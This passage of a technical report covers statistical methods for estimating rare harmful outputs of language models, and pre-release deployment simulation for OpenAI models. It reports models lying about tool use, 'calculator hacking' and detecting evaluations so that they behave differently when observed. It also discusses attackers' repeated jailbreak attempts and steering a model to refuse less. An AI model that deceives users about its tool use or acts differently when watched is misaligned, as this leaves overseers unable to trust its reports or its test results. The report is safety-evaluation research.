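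The paper's precise estimates are mostly for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, which is 10 to 100 times the "five-nines" rate in its title. The study excluded pairs with too few failures to estimate reliably. The algorithm learns from failures, so if a round finds none, the proposal does not change. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a first round of 100,000 problems, the largest size in the study, would find about one failure.

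Arithmetic is also a convenient test case because the evaluator knows every parameter and its distribution, and a program can grade the answers. A chat service's prompts have no such list of parameters, and trusted labels for harm are expensive.

### Importance sampling within strata

An evaluator can also combine importance sampling with strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, did this to monitor classifiers after deployment. Their method allocates labels to strata in proportion to their size, but within each stratum it favours cases that the classifier seems likely to get wrong. They compared its mean squared error with that of plain sampling on six datasets, with error rates from 0.44% to 19%.

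| Dataset and labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| Proprietary data, 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data, 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

On the breast cancer data, stratification compensated for a proposal distribution that did worse than plain sampling. But on a smaller set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone reduced the error by a factor of 3.4, while combining it with stratification reduced the error by a factor of only 2.2. An adaptive form of importance sampling also beat the combination on MNIST.

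Proportional allocation can make the combination worse than importance sampling alone, because it moves labels back to strata that rightly get few under the proposal. Suppose two equally large strata have error rates of 0% and 10%. If the proposal puts 90% of the labels in the second stratum, importance sampling alone has a variance of 0.025/n, while the combination has 0.045/n. The paper's theorem on when the combination is better gives the wrong answer for this example. Giving each stratum the share of labels it would get on average under the proposal fixes the problem. The variance is then never higher than with importance sampling alone, apart from rounding.

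### Making harmful outputs more likely

When harm depends on randomness in the model's outputs, an evaluator can change the distribution of responses instead of the distribution of prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated H(x) for individual prompts this way in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the 313 openly harmful requests they tested when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

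To make harmful responses more common, the researchers made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this altered model and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

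The weights are harder to control for long responses, because each weight is a product of ratios, one per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the ratios are independent and each has an average square of 1.02. The average squared weight is then about 52 after 200 tokens and about 20,000 after 500, so a few responses dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore used mixtures of the two models and switched to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't change the weight. They chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

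The paper's comparison cannot confirm its smallest estimates, one of which is as low as 5 in a trillion, because the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain responses contained no harm. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

An evaluator can learn little about expected harm from a precise estimate for one prompt. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased one request 25 times, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 7 million for the original to 1 in 700 for the worst paraphrase. The evaluator still has to average over many prompts from real traffic, and sampling outputs more efficiently does not reduce Var(H).

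### Splitting partial responses

Splitting methods make copies of partial responses that seem to be moving towards harm. They work because a very small probability can be the product of several moderate ones. Suppose a response passes through five stages before it becomes harmful, and 10% of the responses at each stage reach the next. The probability of harm is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent runs at each stage, the relative variance is 5 · 0.9/(0.1 · 1,000) = 0.045, so the relative standard error is 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million responses to reach the same error. Real gains are smaller because copies share the same beginning, so they are not independent.

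Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a splitting method from physics. The algorithm starts N responses with a weight of 1/N each and extends them all by a few tokens. It then sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful, and resamples each group so that all groups have about the same number of responses. It divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The algorithm repeats these steps until the responses are complete, then adds up the weights of the harmful ones.

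Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, and redrawing produces 500 dangerous and 500 ordinary ones. The dangerous group keeps its total weight of 1%, so each partial response in it has a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, because redrawing preserves each group's total weight and the original model generates every token. The method applies stratified sampling repeatedly as the model generates its responses.

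The main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. An automatic classifier rated about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations of one opening as toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples. The table shows the spread between runs and how many times fewer samples the method needed than plain sampling.

| Basis for grouping | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Gain |
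|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activations, then toxicity score (best version) | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone was a poor guide because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Internal activations were more useful early in a story. But even in the best version, the standard deviation was larger than the estimate, so a single run was nearly useless. With that version's gain, reaching a relative standard error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples.

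Liu, Didier and colleagues also report that the average estimates differed from the reference rate by as little as 1%. The reference rate came from about a million plain samples, which contained only 13 toxic stories, so its relative standard error is about 28%. The small differences are therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Estimates from two rival methods that learn a proposal distribution, including the one by Angell and colleagues, varied more between runs than estimates from plain sampling would have.

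In a second test, on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the reported failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to estimate with plain sampling. The splitting method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%.

### Using the model's own probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and plain sampling discards this information. Suppose only the last word of a response remains to be sampled, and the model gives a 2% probability to a slur. With plain sampling, an evaluator records a harmful response one time in 50 and a harmless one otherwise. Recording 0.02 every time instead removes the randomness of the last word.

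*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to every token. It uses a potential φ, a function that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. For each sampled response, the method starts with the value of φ for the empty response and adds, at each step, the expected change in φ from the next token. It then averages these totals. If φ always equals the true chance of harm, the expected changes are all zero and the starting value is the exact answer. A less accurate φ leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it less precise than plain sampling.

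The control-variate version prevents this loss. If μ̂₀ is an ordinary unbiased estimate and μ̂_φ is the estimate from the potential, it calculates

μ̂₀ − α(μ̂₀ − μ̂_φ)

As with a judge-based correction, choosing α independently of the sample does not bias the result, and with the best α the variance is never higher than that of μ̂₀. Here the model's own probabilities make the difference in the brackets exactly zero on average, so the evaluator needs no extra judge calls to estimate that average. In a test on a measure of how far two models differ, the potential alone increased the variance for a small share of prompts, by a median of 13%. Fitting α turned this increase into a 3% reduction.

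The gains depend greatly on the type of event. For the frequency of exact phrases, the median variance was only 1.2% of plain sampling's with the same amount of computation, among the 3,700 phrases with reliable results. This could help a developer estimate how often a model writes a forbidden phrase or an unsafe command. For ranges of a readability score, which depends on the whole text as harm usually does, learned potentials reduced the variance by a median of only 12% compared with an existing importance-sampling method. The estimate also requires the score that a response would get if it stopped after each token, so this approach suits automatic scores much better than human labels.

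### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Importance sampling and splitting both have to produce some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with methods that can work without any. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. The true probabilities, estimated from 4.3 billion runs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times.

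Their main extrapolation method splits the model's final activations on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real sample did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

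Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation gave overestimates. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased overall, but its errors were more scattered. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates.

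Extrapolation could still be the only option when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. The evidence so far comes from single tokens in tiny models, so these methods are not ready to estimate the harm of a chat service.

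A different kind of extrapolation forecasts the worst prompt that a system will meet. Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict this from a smaller evaluation set, as Angell and colleagues recount. They found it too expensive to estimate each prompt's probability of harm by sampling, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. Angell and colleagues replaced this substitute with their own estimates. If a share s of prompts have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one among m prompts is

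1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.001 and m = 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Prompts on new subjects would be a harder test. The forecast is also for the worst prompt, which can get much worse while expected harm barely changes.

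### When a proposal misses some failures

A proposal that misses a group of failures usually gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Suppose the improved chat service has two dangerous topics. Each makes up 0.01% of traffic, and 5% of the responses on each are harmful, so the total rate of harmful responses is 10 in a million. The evaluator knows about only one of the topics and uses 90% of 10,000 labels on it and the other 10% on ordinary traffic as defensive mixing.

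The known topic produces about 450 harmful responses, and the estimate is typically 5.0 in a million, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 5.5, but the true rate is twice as high. The 1,000 ordinary draws have only a 0.5% chance of including a harmful response on the unknown topic. If they do, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the average correct over many repetitions, but an evaluator who runs the procedure once will almost certainly report half the true rate.

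Liu, Didier and colleagues showed the same effect on real models. They built proposals for very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rate of a broader category that included milder stories. The true rate was 29 in 100,000, but the two proposal-based methods gave 11 and 12. The splitting method gave between 28 and 33, because its samples came from the original model. In their test on harmful requests, one proposal-based method estimated a rate of zero in all five runs for a category with a true rate of 0.25%.

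Common diagnostics can miss this problem. The average weight over all draws should be close to 1, and a much lower value means the proposal leaves out part of the traffic. But in the example, the average is close to 1 with defensive mixing. Another diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated over the failures. A low value means a few failures dominate the estimate. In the example, all 450 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 450, the maximum possible. In the toxic-story test, random grouping had by far the highest effective sample size, although 91% of its runs found no toxic stories.

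Failures found without the proposal are a better check on it. The evaluator can take harmful responses from user reports, red-team tests or earlier random samples and calculate the weight each would have received. A weight close to the maximum of 1/λ shows that the proposal neglects that kind of failure. If the proposal covers all of 20 failures from a plain random sample, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misses less than 14% of failures. This calculation does not work for user reports, because users notice some harms more than others.

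The evaluator can also try the method on a more common event, such as mild harm, for which plain sampling gives a reliable answer. Success there is only partial evidence that the method works for severe harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that test events that are realistic, rare and verifiable at once are difficult to construct, and its main tests only check whether particular tokens appear in the output.

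The ordinary draws give an upper limit on missed harm, and this limit does not depend on the proposal. If 1,000 ordinary draws contain no harmful response outside the known topic, the 95% upper limit for harm elsewhere is 0.3%, or 300 times the true total. Lowering the limit to the true total of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary draws with no such response.

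## When real inputs differ from the sample

Stratified sampling and control variates estimate the harm rate for the inputs the evaluator sampled from. After release, users may ask about different things, attackers may search for prompts that break the system, and the model may behave differently than it did in tests. Each of these differences can change the real harm rate by more than the sampling error.

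### Sampling error and bias

Let P be the distribution that the evaluator sampled from and R the distribution of inputs after release, with expected harm μ_P and μ_R. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

μ̂ − μ_R = (μ̂ − μ_P) + (μ_P − μ_R)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more labels or a better design. The second part is bias, which stays the same whatever the design. If the estimate is unbiased for the sampled inputs, its mean squared error is

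Var(μ̂) + (μ_P − μ_R)²

Suppose the harm rate is 0.10% in the chat service's logs but rises to 0.13% after release. With 10,000 labels and Neyman allocation, the standard error is 0.013 percentage points and the bias is 0.030, so the typical error is √(0.013² + 0.030²) = 0.033 points. Another 30,000 labels would cost $60,000 and reduce the typical error only to 0.031. They would narrow the usual 95% interval to between 0.087% and 0.113%, which is entirely below the real rate of 0.13%.

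### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can measure this bias by publishing a forecast before release and checking it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
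2. Let the new model write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Grade every response with a language model, using a fixed instruction for each category of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged in a category is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

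The study tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and 9 other kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers, and developers using OpenAI's API, so the forecasts do not cover them. The "real" rates are also based on a grader's flags, so an error the grader makes equally often before and after release would not show up in the comparison.

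The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

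Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts test set in the first comparison involved extremism. Its prompts on this topic drew no unsafe responses from any of the models, so it could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but this comparison rests on very few cases.

It is easier to predict which of two models has the higher rate than to predict either rate, because an error that affects both simulated rates equally cancels when they are compared. A judge's bias cancels in a control variate in the same way.

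The forecast rates also tracked the real ones. Across 60 category-model pairs, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

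The simulation failed to beat this previous-rate baseline in the registered comparison. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's (p = 0.66). Two categories affected the average by far the most, in opposite directions. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 responses, while the real rate was 322 and the previous rate was 268. For lying about tools, it forecast 198, while the real rate was 207 and the previous rate was 65.

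Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the other 9. This is a weak defence, because the baseline forecasts no change and so is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change. The simulation also beat rates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

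### Sampling error compared with forecast error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Sampling error cannot explain a miss of this size. If the simulation used one response for each of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, and the exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.3 to 4.4. The table gives the same calculation for other categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

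| Category | Forecast | 95% interval from sampling error | Real rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3–4.4 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1–3.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 112–144 | 322 | 2.5 |
| Hate | 25 | 19–33 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339 | 314–366 | 247 | 1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 179–218 | 207 | 1.04 |

In about half of the 20 categories, the forecast differs from the real rate by more than sampling error would plausibly produce. For fabricated facts, the forecast's relative standard error is only about 6%, but the real rate was 153% higher than the forecast, so halving the standard error through better sampling would have made no practical difference. The forecast for extremism rests on about two cases, so a more precise estimate would be useful there.

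### Changed inputs or an unrealistic environment

Williams and colleagues separated two causes of forecast error by also letting GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Write F for the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S for the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and r for the real rate. Then

F/r = (F/S) · (S/r)

F and S come from the same model and simulation, so F/S measures the effect of changed inputs. S and r come from the same model and inputs, so S/r measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

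The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment alone must therefore have understated the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that ran the real product. They have since fixed this difference.

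Tools remain difficult to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. But an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. In a separate test on about 120,000 internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model could also use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI has since run a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

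The inputs mattered less in this study, but the models were close successors in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show what would happen if a model's capabilities changed a lot. A new tool or a world event can also change what people ask.

Rates also changed while a model was in use. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period themselves.

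### Public conversations and very rare failures

Outside evaluators usually cannot see a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which holds conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

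*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Of the forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A WildChat forecast of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with real rates from about 1 to 110 per 100,000, so such forecasts can help distinguish rare failures from common ones but are too imprecise to use as rates. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

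An evaluator outside the company also cannot read the model's private reasoning, which the graders used when identifying some kinds of misbehaviour. Without it, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Simulation with uniform sampling cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to draw more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

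Stratified sampling would reduce the sampling error for rare failures, but not the environment error. A stratified sample could have estimated the simulated rate of calculator hacking much more precisely, but the forecast would still have been far too low. Stratifying old conversations also cannot reveal a failure that occurs only with a new feature, because none of the old conversations use that feature.

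### Reweighting to new traffic

If the evaluator knows how the inputs will change, reweighting the existing labels can correct the estimate. The harm rate under the new distribution is

μ_R = Σ P(x) · w(x) · H(x), with w(x) = R(x)/P(x)

These are importance sampling weights, used here to adjust the estimate from old traffic to new. With strata, the evaluator only needs each stratum's new share of traffic. If the chat service's medical questions, where failures are six times as common as elsewhere, grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, the expected rate rises from 0.10% to 0.3 · 0.4% + 0.7 · 0.067% = 0.17%. This assumes that the new medical questions are as risky as the old ones. That may be wrong if the service has started to attract patients with rarer diseases, and correcting the estimate would then require new labels.

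The weights also limit how much the harm rate can rise. If no input becomes more than c times as common, the new rate is at most c times the old one. If R instead replaces 1% of the traffic with unknown inputs, the harm rate can rise by up to one percentage point, which is ten times the chat service's original rate.

Reweighting fails when the new traffic contains inputs that the old traffic lacked, because P(x) is zero for these inputs and no weight can represent them. It is also unreliable when the inputs existed but were very rare. Suppose a type of request made up 1 in 100,000 of the old inputs and will make up 10% of the new ones. Each such request has a weight of 10,000. A plain random sample of 10,000 labels has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of the new traffic.

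The effective sample size, n/E[w²], roughly measures the loss, where the average is over the old traffic. In this example E[w²] is about 1,000, so a million old labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels from the new traffic. The evaluator should label 1,000 inputs from the new traffic instead.

### Attackers and the worst input

An average over ordinary traffic says almost nothing about the worst input. Every input contributes P(x)H(x) to the average, and no contribution is negative, so

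H(x) ≤ μ/P(x)

If the chat service's overall failure rate is 0.1%, a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic can fail at most 10% of the time. For a prompt that makes up one in a million, the same calculation gives a limit of 1,000, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. Rare prompts could therefore fail every time, and the harm function may contain isolated failures that testing neighbouring prompts would not reveal.

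Attackers look for these prompts. Once an attacker finds such a prompt x*, the relevant rate is H(x*), which the evaluator's average over P does not bound. Reweighting cannot help, because attackers choose R after the evaluation and change it whenever the developer blocks something.

An attacker can also overcome a low failure rate just by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 50% with about 69,000 attempts and 95% with about 300,000. A program can make this many attempts unless the developer limits how fast it can send them or blocks the account. If the developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker can still get the same overall chance by making about ten times as many attempts.

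Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmful requests succeeds 1% of the time and the others never do, so the average is again 1 in 100,000. An attacker who tries a new random request each time still has a 63% chance of success in 100,000 attempts, but one who repeats a single random request 100,000 times has only about a 0.1% chance, because that request must be one of the vulnerable ones.

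*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models both cases by letting the success probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The chance that all n attempts fail shrinks roughly like n^(−α) when the attempts repeat one request, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters, and exponentially when each attempt uses a new request. Neither calculation covers an attacker who learns from failed attempts and so may succeed much sooner.

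Attack benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed, which is different from expected harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes benchmarks that measure the chance of getting past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons within one attempt. Gray Swan's public competitions report successes per attempt, counting every user message as an attempt. These rates depend on the attackers' skill and persistence as well as on the model, so an evaluator cannot use them as rates for ordinary users or for attackers with more time.

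### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The evaluator then measures a different harm function, H_T(x), and the estimate has a bias of E[H_T(X) − H(X)] even if the test inputs match real traffic. Suppose the chat service's model detects 60% of test prompts and is half as likely to cause harm on those. The measured harm rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.10%, and labelling more responses would not remove this bias.

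Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

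A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so these tests would overestimate the risk. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

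Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a comparison in which only 5 of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complied with requests when it seemed to be observed and when it didn't. But a gap of less than 1% can still matter when harm is rare. If a model produced harm in an extra 0.5% of real responses, the chat service's harm rate would be six times the test estimate.

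According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested.

Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from each of six groups of traditional evaluations. Its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming.

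However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, and the earlier responses may look unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues found that the model used in a real conversation affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after they replaced up to nine of the final messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible.

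If a system is already in use, the evaluator can avoid most of this problem by labelling the responses the system gave to real users. A new model has no such responses, so its developer has to rely on a simulation until release.

### Checks after release

A developer who repeats the measurement after each release and compares the forecasts with the real rates learns how large the forecast errors usually are. For GPT-5.4, 17 of the 20 real rates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the forecast. If the chat service's forecasts were equally accurate, the real rate after a forecast of 0.10% would usually be between about 0.04% and 0.25%. The exact sampling interval of 0.076% to 0.161% would be much too narrow as a forecast.

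A developer can also check the environment before release by simulating the current model, whose real rate is already known. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But across all nine categories with published figures, this correction improves four forecasts and worsens four, so the check is more useful for warning that a forecast may be off than for correcting it.

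The evaluator should run the judge on new traffic and recalculate the stratum weights. Suppose the share of flagged responses in the chat service rises from 1.09% to 2%. Using the new weights with the old harm rates gives an estimated harm rate of 0.175%. But if only false alarms have increased, the real rate is still 0.10%, and if only harmful responses have increased, it is about 1.1%. To see which is closer to the truth, the evaluator could label 200 flagged responses from the new traffic for $400. About 9 would be harmful in the first case and about 100 in the second. The unflagged stratum needs new labels too, because the judge may miss new kinds of harm.

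**The evaluator should report attack results separately.** If a share a of traffic comes from attackers who succeed at a rate s, and the harm rate on the remaining traffic is μ, the overall harm rate is (1 − a)μ + a·s. With μ = 0.1% and s = 10%, the overall rate is 0.11% if attackers send 0.1% of the traffic and 0.30% if they send 2%. A single combined figure would not show how much the rate depends on a, which can change overnight. OpenAI likewise treats adversarial auditing and deployment simulation as separate kinds of evidence. The evaluator should report the attack success rate along with how many attempts each attacker had, what the attackers knew about the system, and whether they could adapt to its responses.
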